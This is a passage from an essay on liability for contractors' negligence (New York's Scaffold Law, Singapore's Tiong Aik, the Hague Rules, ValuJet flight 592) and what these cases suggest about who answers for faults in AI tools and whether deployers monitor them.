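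An office landlord can therefore be liable when a painter falls from a subcontractor's broken ladder, even if the landlord has never visited the site. *The Costs of Labor Law 240 on New York's Economy* (Hattery, Geddes and Kay, 2013) explains that the original 1885 law applied only to a person "employing or directing another", and that the legislature extended it to owners and contractors generally in 1969. New York's highest court had called the duty "absolute" in 1923, and in 1948 it stopped defendants from using the worker's own carelessness as a defense.

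"Absolute" is a slight exaggeration, because the worker must still show that a missing or inadequate safety device contributed to the accident, and he loses if his own conduct was the only cause. But he doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless, so the rule is closer to strict liability than to the duty in *Kondis*. He can also sue under section 200 of the same law, which *Labor Law Updates* (Garry and Ciobanu, 2016) summarises as "the common law codified", but there he must prove negligence.

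Owners matter so much in these cases because an injured worker usually cannot sue his own employer. Workers' compensation pays him limited benefits without proof of fault, and in return he gives up the right to sue. The owner and the main contractor are often the only parties he can sue for full damages.

### What the owner can recover

An owner facing this liability will want a subcontractor to cover it, but Section 5-322.1 of New York's General Obligations Law limits how far a construction contract can shift it. The section voids a promise to indemnify a party for injury or damage caused by that party's own negligence, "whether such negligence be in whole or in part" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-322.1*).

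The section allows considerable recovery. Suppose the painter wins $1 million from the main contractor, which has an indemnity from the painting subcontractor.

| Main contractor's fault | What the indemnity promises | Recovery under the indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| None, and liable only under section 240(1) | Full cover | $1 million |
| 30%, with the subcontractor at fault for the rest | Cover "to the fullest extent permitted by law" | $700,000 |
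| 30%, with the subcontractor at fault for the rest | Full cover, whoever was at fault | Nothing |

New York's highest court ruled on the last kind of clause in *Itri Brick & Concrete v. Aetna* (1997) and on the narrower kind in *Brooks v. Judlau Contracting* (2008). A negligent contractor can thus end up worse off with a broad clause than with a narrow one. The contractor may still seek contribution, but if the subcontractor employed the painter, the workers' compensation law allows that claim only for certain grave injuries.

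Insurance is the other way to recover. FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law* leaves insurance contracts and workers' compensation agreements valid. A main contractor can therefore insure itself against its own negligence, and can require the subcontractor to buy a policy that names the main contractor as an insured. This shifts much of the cost that the indemnity could not. It weakens the rule if the aim is to make careless firms pay, although an insurer can inspect the site and raise the premium after an accident.

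Public owners do shift much of the cost in practice. Hattery and colleagues report that one insurer's member school districts in New York faced 270 Scaffold Law cases between 1989 and 2010. Most closed without payment by the insurer or the district, and in many of them the contractors' insurers paid instead, though the districts remained answerable to the injured workers. The school insurer spent more on legal fees and expenses (over $2.7 million) than on settlements (about $2.4 million).

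Most US states have an anti-indemnity rule for construction. The weakest rules void only promises to cover harm that was entirely the protected party's fault. Stricter ones, like New York's, also stop a party from passing on liability for its own share of the fault when others contributed. Outside construction, the New York State Senate's *Certain Prohibited Contracts and Provisions of Contracts* lists bans on agreements that free landlords and caterers from liability for their own negligence. Colorado's legislature has included an anti-indemnity clause in its AI law.

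### The arithmetic of indemnity

The case for these rules rests on moral hazard. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, for which the deployer is liable. Monitoring would cost $40,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%.

Spending $40,000 on monitoring cuts the expected harm from $200,000 a year (2% of $10 million) to $100,000, so a deployer that bears the whole loss should do it.

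Now suppose the vendor has agreed to indemnify a share *s* of the loss. The deployer still pays the full cost of monitoring but receives only part of the benefit. If it cares only about money, it will monitor when

(1 − *s*) × $100,000 ≥ $40,000.

This holds as long as *s* is no more than 60%.

| Share the vendor covers | Deployer's yearly saving from monitoring | Saving minus the $40,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
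| 0% | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $20,000 | −$20,000 |
| 100% | $0 | −$40,000 |

Once the vendor covers more than 60% of the loss, the deployer saves money by not monitoring, although monitoring is still worth $60,000 a year to everyone combined. If monitoring cost only $5,000, the deployer would keep doing it until the vendor covered more than 95% of the loss. Indemnities therefore most discourage expensive monitoring, such as having doctors review a sample of cases by hand.

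The deployer also faces losses that no vendor will cover. Suppose the same failure would lead a regulator to revoke the deployer's licence, which is worth $4 million. Monitoring then saves the deployer another $40,000 a year (1% of $4 million), which is just enough to make monitoring worthwhile even under a full indemnity. A regulator's power to revoke a licence can preserve an incentive to monitor that the indemnity would otherwise remove.

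An anti-indemnity rule like New York's would give the deployer a reason to monitor, because the deployer could not pass its own share of the blame to the vendor. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm the precaution would prevent. By that test, a deployer that refuses to spend $40,000 on monitoring to prevent $100,000 of expected harm is negligent. If a court assigned it half the blame, it would lose $5 million per accident. Counting only the accidents that monitoring would have prevented, that is an expected loss of $50,000 a year, which is more than the monitoring costs. If the deployer monitors properly and the vendor's carelessness causes the harm anyway, the vendor would still have to indemnify it in full.

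### Making monitoring a condition of cover

An economist might reply that the law doesn't need to intervene, because the vendor gains from monitoring and can bargain for it. If the deployer monitors, a vendor that covers 80% of the loss saves $80,000 a year, while the deployer loses $20,000. The vendor can cut its price by, say, $30,000 in return for a promise to monitor, and both firms come out ahead. Insurers routinely make similar bargains, such as requiring a warehouse to install sprinklers.

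This is a good reply when the vendor can check that the monitoring happens. Suppose the vendor offers full cover but may refuse to pay if it can prove that the deployer did not monitor. A deployer that skips the work saves $40,000. It also faces a 2% chance of an accident, followed by some chance *q* that the vendor can prove the breach and leave it with the $10 million loss. It will monitor only if

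*q* × $200,000 ≥ $40,000,

so the vendor needs at least a 20% chance of proving the breach.

Sprinklers and scaffold guard rails are easy to inspect, but it is much harder to prove that nobody thought about an alert before closing it. In the triage example, the log would show that the analyst had closed the chest-pain alert, but it would look much the same if the analyst had first studied the alert for ten minutes. The vendor could check from its own servers whether anyone had opened the performance reports, but could not easily tell whether the hospital had compared the recommendations with its own patient records.

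Better logs would help, as would surprise tests in which the vendor plants a false alert to see whether anyone responds. But if these checks cost more than the monitoring saves, the vendor may prefer to raise its price and accept the extra accidents.

The reply also fails if the vendor is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. A start-up with $500,000 that promises to cover the whole $10 million can't lose more than $500,000, so monitoring saves it only $5,000 a year (1% of $500,000). It has little reason to insist on monitoring that costs $40,000, and may sign a generous indemnity because it could never pay most of it.

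A wealthy deployer that understands this still has a strong incentive to monitor, because it would have to pay the remaining $9.5 million itself. Monitoring therefore saves it $95,000 a year. The danger is that its managers treat the indemnity as worth $10 million.

If the deployer is also poor, neither firm may have an incentive to monitor. Suppose the deployer has $2 million. Monitoring saves it $20,000 a year and the start-up $5,000, so even together they would not pay the $40,000 it costs. When the harm occurs, the injured people collect at most $2.5 million of the $10 million they lost. Voiding the indemnity would not help, because a deployer with less than $4 million has too little at stake to pay for monitoring even without an indemnity. The law would need to require insurance or make a richer firm answerable. The Scaffold Law usually reaches a richer party by making the owner liable,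 since the owner has at least the building as an asset.

### The dispute over New York's law

The Scaffold Law should offer some evidence on whether this kind of liability makes people safer. The best-known study of this, dated December 2013 and released in February 2014, is by Hattery and colleagues for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a research institute of the State University of New York. They concluded that the law causes about 677 extra injuries a year because it "blunts employers' incentives to invest in worker safety".

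Hurd (2014), in *Study Suggesting N.Y. Scaffold Law Causes Injuries Misuses Statistical Techniques*, called this idea counterintuitive, since firms that must pay for injuries should be more willing to prevent them. Hurd, a Cornell economist who studies unions and labour law, wanted New York to keep the statute. The arithmetic above supports him on this point, since a firm that must pay $10 million whether or not it was careless still saves $100,000 a year by halving the risk.

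Liability could still fail to encourage care if insurance absorbed the cost. Hurd pointed out that the study did not report whether premiums for this insurance were experience-rated, meaning based on each firm's own accident record. If they were not, a careless firm would pay about the same as a careful one, and the insurance would act like an indemnity with a very high *s*. Changing how insurers set premiums could then be an alternative to repealing the liability.

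The estimate of 677 comes from a study that compared reported non-fatal injury rates from 2000 to 2010 in four kinds of construction work affected by the law with rates in five other industries, such as manufacturing, retail and warehousing. It found that the gap between construction and the other industries was wider in New York than elsewhere by about 5.5 injuries per 1,000 full-time workers. It then multiplied this difference by the 123,000 New Yorkers in the affected occupations.

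New York's reported injury rates were lower than the average state's in all four kinds of construction work, including 6.83 per 100 workers in roofing against 7.84, and 3.21 in residential building against 5.50. The 677 "extra" injuries arise because New York's factories, shops and warehouses compared even better with those in other states. The law might explain that pattern, but so might anything else that makes New York's factories unusually safe or its builders more likely to report injuries.

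Hurd listed several such possibilities: that unionised workers report more injuries, that undocumented immigrants report fewer, and that New York does more building at height. He also objected that the study used a method designed to measure the effect of a change in the law, although the Scaffold Law did not change during the period.

The result's statistical significance is also doubtful. In the first three versions of the study's calculation, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. It became highly significant only in the fourth, which adjusted for similarities among figures from the same state. That adjustment is unreliable when only one state has the law, and it can make a result look far more certain than it is.

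The study's other evidence came from Illinois, which repealed a similar law in 1995. From 1992 to 1995, Illinois had 8.92 fatal falls a year per 100,000 construction workers, compared with 7.25 in New York. From 1996 to 2011, the Illinois rate averaged 5.51 and New York's averaged 7.41. This evidence is better because the law did change and employers can't easily hide a death. But it compares only two states, and Illinois had roughly 250,000 construction workers, so one death changes its yearly rate by about 0.4.

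The evidence on non-fatal injuries in Illinois is much weaker. The study's summary says the state's rate exceeded New York's by 2.7 per 100 workers before the repeal and was 0.7 below it afterwards. But the "before" figure covers 1998 to 2006, after the repeal, and the study notes elsewhere that it had no earlier data on non-fatal injuries for Illinois.

Supporters of the law also claim more than the data support. They say that New York's safety record is better than the national average. That is true of reported non-fatal construction injuries (4.58 per 100 workers against 6.32), but the state's rate of fatal falls was slightly worse (6.51 per 100,000 against 6.11). Differences in reporting could explain part of the contrast between the two measures. Neither side has shown convincingly how the law affects safety.

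The evidence that the law raises costs is stronger. For three kinds of construction work, insurers' figures for expected claims were more than twice as high in New York as in the next highest of the large states compared. New York City's school construction agency settled one claim for $1.1 million on a project worth about $2.6 million.

The total is much less certain. The study estimated that nearly $800 million of public and nearly $1.5 billion of private construction spending "may be associated with" insurance for work at height. It put the claims and legal costs associated with the Scaffold Law itself at about $110 million a year. The study had no good data on how much of the insurance spending a reform would save, so it modelled a saving of 100% as an upper limit. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the group that commissioned the study presented the public spending estimate, which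 covered all insurance for work at height, as a minimum cost of the law, telling the public that the law "diverts at least $785 million of public money".

That group was the New York Civil Justice Institute, which paid $82,800 for the study. According to the Center for Popular Democracy's *Fatally Flawed* (2014), the institute shared an office with the Lawsuit Reform Alliance of New York, which campaigns against the Scaffold Law. The Center works with unions and campaigns to keep the law. *Fatally Flawed* also objects to the study's figures on rising insurance costs at the New York area's transport authority, because the figures for earlier years left out divisions with large construction budgets.

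The Rockefeller Institute's director, Thomas Gais, then disowned the report, telling the Chronicle of Higher Education that its main analytical section "is just really awful" (Basken, 2014, *Its Integrity Questioned, SUNY Institute Retreats From Politically Tinged Study*). Gais blamed poor quality control and denied any bias, saying the institute would have received the money whatever it wrote. Geddes, who wrote the section, defended the work and found the accusation of bias "deeply offensive". Hattery also stood by the report but accepted that critics had a valid concern about the factors it left out.

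The institute said that the funder did not try to influence the research design, the data or the analysis. Documents released later showed that the head of the Lawsuit Reform Alliance had emailed comments to the researchers, including two pages of suggestions, according to ISHN's *Accusations fly over controversial NY Scaffold Law study* (2014). The institute refused to release the final draft, so outsiders could not tell whether the comments had changed anything. The flaws in the calculations are a better reason to distrust the 677 figure than the funding is, because they exist no matter who paid for the study.

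A more recent analysis, reported by Newsday, found that repealing the law could save at least $560 million on the redevelopment of Penn Station. The law was still in force in July 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 240*. Opponents would prefer a rule that reduces a worker's damages when the worker was partly at fault. That change would leave owners answerable for their contractors, which is the part of the law most relevant to AI.

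None of these studies tested anti-indemnity rules. A useful test would compare accident rates before and after a state adopted one, ideally with data on who paid the claims. Until someone does that, the case for extending such rules to AI rests mainly on the arithmetic and on how hard it is to verify monitoring.

### The case against: Singapore's leaking responsibility

In *Tiong Aik*, Singapore's highest court refused to extend non-delegable duties to ordinary building defects. The case concerned the Seaview, a development of 546 flats completed in 2008. Its problems included bad smells in kitchens and bathrooms and leaves that kept falling into the swimming pool. The body that managed the shared property for the flat owners sued the developer, the main contractor, the architect and one of the architect's subcontractors. It argued that the main contractor and the architect should be liable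 for any negligence by the firms they had hired.

In *Management Corporation Strata Title Plan No 3322 v Mer Vue Developments* (2016), the Singapore High Court found that the main contractor and the architect had chosen their subcontractors with proper care. It declined to hold them or the developer liable for the subcontractors' negligence. The management corporation appealed only against the main contractor and the architect, so the higher court did not decide whether the developer owed a non-delegable duty.

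The Singapore Court of Appeal used the five features from *Woodland* as a minimum test and added that a new duty must also be fair and reasonable. The managers failed the test mainly because they had never been in the builder's or architect's care. Their organisation did not exist until the building work was over. The court contrasted them with patients, pupils and employees, who are under someone else's control while the danger exists.

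The managers could also protect themselves. They had a contract claim against the developer, and the main contractor and its subcontractors had given warranties that passed to them. The contract claim was worth little only because the managers and the flat owners had failed to add all the consenting owners to the lawsuit in time. The developer could have asked the main contractor to accept liability for every subcontractor. The court said that if no contractor would agree to that, the industry was not prepared to accept the wider liability.

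The managers, like Lady Hale in *Woodland*, pointed to the danger that a contractor might be unable to pay damages. The court accepted that a flat owner might have to sue such a firm, but regarded this as an ordinary risk of buying property. It also thought it would be too harsh to make a builder liable for specialist work that the builder might not be qualified to do or supervise.

The court quoted a deeper objection from Murray Gleeson, an Australian chief justice, who asked how a hospital can ensure that a surgeon is never careless, and what a duty to ensure care can mean if nobody can fulfil it. One answer is that the duty holder has to pay when care fails, not prevent every failure, and it can plan for that by choosing good contractors, checking their work, buying insurance and obtaining indemnities. Gleeson's objection is stronger when the duty falls on a small firm that can do none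 of these things.

The court still left in place the judge's finding that Singapore's building control statute creates non-delegable duties about structural safety and approved plans, and it refused to limit non-delegable duties to physical injury. Parliament wanted buildings to be structurally sound but expected buyers to look out for poor tiling and other bad workmanship themselves.

A similar line could separate claims about AI. If a shop buys an AI system that forecasts its sales badly because the vendor's contractor mishandled the data, the shop resembles the managers of the Seaview. It lost money in a commercial deal and could have negotiated a warranty, at least if some vendor was willing to offer one. A patient whom the triage tool sends to the wrong queue, like the worker under the crane, had no chance to negotiate.

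## Carriage: seaworthy ships and contracted aircraft maintenance

A merchant sending goods by sea resembles the managers of the Seaview more than a hospital patient, because it usually stands to lose only money and can ask for protection in its contract with the carrier. In the nineteenth century, asking did not help much. The common law treated every carrier as promising that its ship was fit for the voyage, however careful the carrier had been, and carriers responded by writing wider and wider exclusions into their contracts. Lord Hamblen (2021), in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*, explains that the big shipping lines were strong enough to make cargo owners accept these terms.

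Governments eventually agreed on a compromise, the Hague Rules of 1924. The convention relaxed the carrier's promise that the ship was seaworthy, but stopped carriers from contracting out of what remained of that promise. More than 95 states have ratified it or its amended version, the Hague-Visby Rules.

### The Hague Rules

Under Article III rule 1, the carrier must use due diligence, both before the voyage and as it begins, to see that the ship is seaworthy, that it has a proper crew and equipment, and that its holds are fit for the cargo. If unseaworthiness damages the cargo, the carrier must prove that it exercised due diligence.

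In the Hague-Visby version, which appears in the UK's *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971*, Rule 8 of the same article voids any term in a contract of carriage that frees the carrier from liability for negligence or for failing in its duties under the article. It also voids terms that reduce this liability, unless the Rules allow them, and terms that give the carrier the benefit of insurance. Without the ban on insurance terms, a carrier could require each merchant to insure its goods and then leave the merchant's insurer to bear the loss.

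Rule 8 covers only the contract of carriage. A carrier can still ask a repair yard for an indemnity, so the yard may end up paying for a failure while the carrier remains liable to the merchant. New York's construction law, by contrast, restricts the indemnities that firms in the chain give one another.

### The Muncaster Castle

The leading case on due diligence, *Riverstone Meat v Lancashire Shipping* (1961), is usually called the *Muncaster Castle*, after the ship. Early in 1953, Lloyd's Register surveyed the ship. Lloyd's is a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition. The surveyors needed to see the storm valves, which keep the sea from flowing back up the drainage pipes. A superintendent acting for the owner instructed a repair yard to remove the valves' inspection covers and put them back afterwards. The yard's fitter put the covers back but did not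 tighten the nuts properly.

The ship sailed to Australia and in May loaded cases of ox tongues at Sydney for London. By then the nuts had worked loose. Seawater got into the hold and damaged 113 cases, according to the trial summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of shipping case notes. The final judgment was for only £974 plus interest and costs, as the ship insurer Gard notes in *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence* (2009).

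The cargo owner accepted that the shipowner itself had taken care. The yard was reputable and the superintendent competent. Prudent shipowners did not have anyone watch a skilled fitter tighten nuts. Looking at the nuts or tapping them with a spanner would not have revealed the fault, according to the CML CMI Database.

The carrier therefore argued that it could have done nothing more, and it won at trial and in the Court of Appeal. The appeal judges thought the Rules required a carrier to exercise diligence itself, not to ensure that everyone else had done so. According to the CML CMI Database's summary of their reasoning, a carrier could prove its diligence by showing that it had hired a reputable contractor and that its own representative had supervised the work with care. Ships had become complicated, and a careful owner performed its duty by giving specialised work to specialists.

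The judges also thought it would be absurd to make a carrier liable for the work of everybody who had ever worked on its ship. Someone who bought a vessel second-hand would then be liable for hidden bad work by the original builder, or for a faulty part that a distant supplier had made years earlier. No shipowner could discharge such a duty. The judges relied on *Angliss v P&O* (1927), in which a carrier was not liable for concealed bad work by shipbuilders. The House of Lords had recently approved that decision in *Davie*, the case of the worker injured by a badly hardened tool.

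### The Lords' answer

All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed with the courts below, partly because of the history of the words "due diligence". The drafters of the Hague Rules had taken the words from earlier statutes, especially the US Harter Act of 1893, and courts had already decided what they meant. In an 1895 case, a ship's carpenter had closed a porthole badly, and the English Court of Appeal would not let the owner escape liability by showing that it had appointed somebody competent. Two years later, a New York court required diligence "in the work itself", because owners could otherwise avoid responsibility by hiring reputable agents.

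The Lords also saw no sensible distinction between employees and contractors. One of the appeal judges had accepted that the ship's own engineers could have refitted the covers, and the owner would certainly have been liable if they had done it carelessly. If the owner were not liable for the yard's carelessness, the merchant's rights would depend on a staffing decision it knew nothing about, much as in Lady Hale's example of the three swimmers. No one had suggested a workable test for deciding which contractors an owner should be liable for. Lord Keith added that merchants had already lost the old guarantee of a seaworthy ship, and would have to look elsewhere for a remedy if the carrier were not liable.

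Lord Radcliffe admitted that the wording alone did not make the choice easy. Lord Hamblen quotes him as holding that carriers "must answer for anything that has been done amiss in the work", whether their own officers, contractors or subcontractors did it.

The charge of absurdity also had a good answer. A shipbuilder works before the carrier has the ship, so the carrier has nothing to delegate. The carrier's responsibility begins when the ship comes into its "orbit", and it must then inspect the ship carefully and fix any defects it can find. Repairs are different because the carrier already has the ship and is responsible for its condition, so the yard is doing the carrier's work. Even then, the carrier is not liable for a defect that nobody's carelessness caused and that diligence could not have discovered. The duty therefore resembles the non-delegable duties in hospitals and mines, and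 Lord Wright had mentioned the Hague Rules as a parallel in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal*.

The shipowner and the merchant had both been careful, and the Lords placed the loss on the shipowner, who was better able to recover it. The owner chose the yard and could negotiate the terms of the repair, while the merchant had no dealings with the yard. Gard says a shipowner can do "not very much" beyond acting responsibly and choosing a good contractor, which is true of preventing this particular leak.

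The line between building and repairing leaves some cases unclear. Gard received legal advice, untested in court, that much may depend on whom the contractor was working for. An owner is likely to be responsible for work done on its particular ship. The owner may not be responsible for a defective stock part, such as navigation equipment made for the whole industry, if it chose a reputable supplier.

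The burden of proof makes the duty heavier still. In July 1990 the *Fjord Wind* left Argentina with a cargo of soya beans, and within hours a bearing in the main engine failed. Similar failures had happened over the previous ten years, and the owners had consulted the engine's builders each time, but nobody could find the cause. Nothing suggested that the builders had done poor work, but the carrier lost the case in 2000 because it produced no evidence from them of how they had tried to find and fix the problem. A firm that relies on a specialist may therefore need the specialist's records as well as its skill.

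### A ship with a bad plan

Lord Hamblen's judgment concerned the container ship *CMA CGM Libra*, which ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen in May 2011. Before a ship sails, its officers prepare a passage plan, which sets out the route and marks the dangers along it. An official notice on board warned that many places in and around the port were shallower than the chart showed. The marked channel was deep enough, but leaving it was unsafe. The officers did not put the warning on the chart or in the plan. The master left the channel, and the ship struck a shoal.

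Salvage cost about $9.5 million. Under an old maritime rule, everyone with property on a voyage shares the cost of saving it, unless the carrier's breach of contract caused the danger. Most cargo owners paid, but about 8% refused, so the carrier sued them for roughly $800,000.

The carrier's defence appeared strong. Article IV of the Hague Rules exempts carriers from liability for their crew's mistakes in navigation, and this carrier had provided a competent crew, the right charts and a sound system for planning voyages. It argued that due diligence required nothing more, since only the master could make decisions about navigation.

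The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a prudent owner who knew about the defective plan would plainly have corrected it before letting the ship sail, so the ship was unseaworthy when it left. The exemption for navigation does not protect a carrier whose lack of diligence made the ship unseaworthy. The duty required both a good planning system and care in making this particular plan. An AI deployer that could show only its policies and training records would fail a similar test if the people following them had been careless.

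The duty runs from at least the beginning of loading until the ship starts its voyage, so the ship's condition in that period matters more than when the carelessness occurred. For example, the fitter on the *Muncaster Castle* had done his work one voyage before the ox tongues were loaded.

| What went wrong | Does the carrier answer for it under the seaworthiness duty? |
|---|---|
| A shipbuilder did bad work before the carrier had the ship | Only if careful inspection would have revealed it |
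| A repair yard did careless work on the carrier's ship | Yes, if it left the ship unseaworthy at the start of the voyage |
| Officers made a dangerous plan before departure | Yes |
| An officer made a navigational mistake at sea | Generally not, unless poor systems or an incompetent crew caused it |
| A merchant packed dangerous goods and did not declare them | Not if the carrier had no reason to suspect the danger |

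### ValuJet flight 592

The dangerous cargo on ValuJet flight 592 came from the airline's own maintenance contractor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). ValuJet was growing fast and contracted out its heavy maintenance. In the spring of 1996, the contractor, SabreTech, was preparing three second-hand aircraft for ValuJet in Miami.

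Two of these aircraft needed new oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. Pulling on a mask removes a pin, which releases a spring-loaded mechanism that strikes a small explosive charge. This starts a chemical reaction that produces oxygen and heats the outside of the canister to around 500°F (260°C). A safety cap prevents the mechanism from setting off the charge by accident, and ValuJet's work card required mechanics to fit one to each unused generator they removed.

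SabreTech had no caps. It regarded them as "peculiar expendables", which the contract defined as items SabreTech did not stock. ValuJet was supposed to provide such items unless the two firms agreed that SabreTech would. On SabreTech's reading, the contract covered the caps, but nobody obtained any. SabreTech also had to credit ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late, and its mechanics were working twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week.

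They removed about 144 generators, of which roughly 138 could still fire. The mechanic who signed the work card for one aircraft knew the generators needed caps but had not checked whether anyone had fitted them. An inspector also knew, but signed after a lead mechanic assured him the parts department would take care of it.

The people who handled the generators next knew less about them. Most of the generators were in five cardboard boxes on the floor of the shipping area. SabreTech's director of logistics told staff to clear the floor because a potential customer was coming to inspect the building. A stock clerk saw green "Repairable" tags on the generators and took this to mean they were empty. He packed the boxes to go to ValuJet in Atlanta, and a colleague described the contents as empty on the shipping ticket.

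On 11 May 1996 ValuJet's ramp workers loaded the boxes and three aircraft tyres into the forward hold of flight 592, although the airline's policy was not to carry hazardous materials. At least one generator activated and started a fire. The hold had no smoke detector or fire-extinguishing system. The aircraft crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board.

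### What the inspections missed

ValuJet had audited SabreTech in February 1996, using an industry checklist that covered storage, shipping and scrapped parts. The auditors noted that SabreTech had not displayed its certificate publicly, had inadequate labels on spray bottles, and had incomplete records of some scrapped parts. SabreTech had still not replied in writing when the crash happened. The next audit was due by April 1998.

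The airline also kept three representatives at SabreTech during the work, two of them hired from consulting firms. One of the three said that he saw generators without caps around 10 April, told the mechanics that the generators were dangerous when set off, and later asked several people to move a box of them. Someone moved it after more than three weeks, but he never learned where. The SabreTech staff he named denied that he had raised the matter with them.

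If his account is right, ValuJet found the danger through its monitoring a month before the crash. But the contract did not allow ValuJet's representatives to supervise or control SabreTech's workers, so he could only ask them to address it. The monitoring firm in the triage example has the same weakness.

The NTSB named three probable causes: SabreTech failed to prepare and label the generators properly, ValuJet failed to oversee its contractor, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type. Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592* quotes the board's conclusion that SabreTech might not have mishandled the shipment if ValuJet had made sure the contractor's workers could recognise hazardous materials and knew that the airline had no authority to carry them.

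The FAA recorded 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between the airline's certification in October 1993 and the crash. Yet none of the inspectors with primary responsibility for ValuJet's maintenance had completed an inspection of SabreTech in Miami. One began an inspection there in January 1996 but left after a few hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. The inspector responsible for SabreTech itself oversaw 30 other certificate holders. Two larger FAA reviews of ValuJet did not cover any of its heavy-maintenance contractors.

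An FAA manager testified that ValuJet was hard to oversee because its contractors were spread across the country. With a traditional airline, inspectors could often walk across the street to the hangar. He had asked for more staff, but his office already had enough under the FAA's staffing model, which did not account for an airline's rapid growth.

Information also failed to move within the FAA. In February 1996 a report from its headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its certificate. Headquarters staff passed on some of the concerns, but the local office responsible for ValuJet did not see the report until after the crash. The FAA had also known of five earlier fires started by oxygen generators, including one that destroyed an airliner on the ground in Chicago in 1986. It warned airlines after that fire, but the NTSB found that the FAA took no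 substantive action on the hazard in the following decade.

### Answering for a contractor and inspecting it

ValuJet was responsible for all of this maintenance under a federal rule that is still in force. Section 121.363 of the US regulations (eCFR, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, 1964) makes each airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness and maintenance of its aircraft. The airline may arrange for someone else to do the work, but this "does not relieve" it of the responsibility.

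Section 121.373 also requires the airline to run a system for continually analysing how well its maintenance and inspection programmes are working, and to correct any deficiencies, even if another firm carries out the programmes. If the FAA finds the procedures inadequate, it can order changes.

The *Muncaster Castle* shows why a duty to inspect is not enough. The shipowner had inspected as well as any prudent owner would, so the merchant would have borne the loss under a rule that required only inspection. Making the owner liable for the yard's carelessness covered a fault that no reasonable inspection could find. This also didn't require a regulator to visit the yard or decide how many superintendents an owner should employ.

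But liability applies only after something has gone wrong, and damages cannot replace 110 people as £974 can replace a cargo of ox tongues. Indemnities and insurance can also weaken the threat of liability. The regulator has a chance to act before a crash, because an airline can breach its surveillance duty even while all its aircraft are landing safely.

ValuJet had both kinds of duty, as well as auditors, representatives and a checklist, but they were not enough. Inspections tend to find what inspectors have thought to look for. ValuJet did not require a separate inspection for removing oxygen generators, and its work card left out the manufacturer's instruction about storing or disposing of them. Alaska Airlines' card for the same job told mechanics to discharge the generators and label them as hazardous waste.

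In 2015 the FAA made the duty more specific by adding section 121.368, which requires an airline to be "directly in charge" of important work by outside maintenance firms and to supervise and control it. The airline's representative need not watch every mechanic, but must be available when a question needs a decision. Each month the airline must also give the FAA an up-to-date list of its maintenance contractors, with the addresses where they work and what they do there. A contract like the one with SabreTech, which denied the airline's representatives any control, would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

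The regulator still needs enough people to use the list. After the crash, the FAA reviewed its own performance, and the review recommended a staffing model that would respond faster to changes in workload. The NTSB supported this and asked the FAA to make sure inspectors of repair stations had enough time to do their job.

### What a deployer can check

A hospital that buys the triage tool could take on the airline's two duties, being responsible for the tool and monitoring it. It could copy some of the airline's checks much more easily than others.

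| Check on a ship or aircraft | Equivalent for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Surveying a ship on taking it over | Running the tool on the records of past patients before using it on new ones |
| Signed work cards and lists of contractors | Notices of updates, logs of model versions and a list of the vendor's suppliers, if the contract requires them |
| Making the contractor follow the airline's own manual | Usually none for the model, which the developer builds to its own standards for many customers |
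| Placing a representative in the contractor's workshop | Usually none, because the hospital cannot watch the developer train or change the model |
| Tracking how often engines fail | Tracking how often the tool gives seriously ill patients too low a priority |

A hospital has to test what the model does, because examining its internals would not make up for the missing checks. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and the hospital could not find the chest-pain error by reading them, just as the superintendent could not find the loose nuts by looking.

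The hospital also has to test more than once. A carrier must make its ship seaworthy for each voyage, but a hospital might test a tool only when it buys it, then use it for years while the vendor and developer keep changing it. The nearest equivalent to a new voyage is an update, and the hospital can rerun its tests after each update only if somebody tells it about the change.

The shipping cases also suggest how responsibility for updates might be divided. The original model resembles a ship that someone else built, which the hospital must inspect carefully on arrival. If the vendor adjusts a setting for that hospital alone, the work resembles the fitter's, and the hospital would be responsible for it. An update that the developer sends to all its customers is harder to classify. It resembles a repair because the hospital is already using the tool, but it also resembles Gard's part from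 stock because the developer did not make it specifically for that hospital.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would go further and hold the hospital liable even for a defect in the original tool. The difference makes some sense, because a carrier under the Hague Rules promises only to be diligent about its ship, while a hospital undertakes the diagnosis itself.

The most useful check to copy may be the one on engine failures. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on long routes far from airports must report every unplanned in-flight engine shutdown within 96 hours. They must also calculate the twelve-month average shutdown rate across all their engines of the same type on such aircraft, which they can do without knowing why any engine failed. On the shortest of these routes, if the rate exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours, or one shutdown in 20,000 hours, the airline must look for common causes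 and report to the FAA within 30 days.

A hospital could set a similar limit for triage errors, but it might have too few patients to notice a change quickly. Suppose it sees 3,000 emergency patients a month, and the tool gives a dangerously low priority to one in every 1,000, an average of three serious errors a month. If an update doubles the rate, the average rises to six. But even without the update, chance alone would produce six or more errors in about one month out of twelve, so a single month with six errors would be weak evidence that the update had made the tool worse.

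Across a hundred such hospitals, the same update would raise the monthly total from about 300 to about 600, a rise too large to mistake for chance. The vendor serves all the hospitals, so it is the obvious firm to do the counting. To do that, it needs each hospital to report what happened to its patients, and the hospitals benefit only if the vendor must tell them the result.

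## Banks: outsourced computer systems and incident reporting

A bank that outsources its computer systems depends on suppliers whose work it cannot easily inspect, as the hospital does with its triage tool. Regulators can punish a bank for supervising a supplier poorly. Two British regulators punished the bank TSB for this after it moved its customers to a new system in April 2018 and many of them could not use their accounts.

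### TSB and its 85 subcontractors

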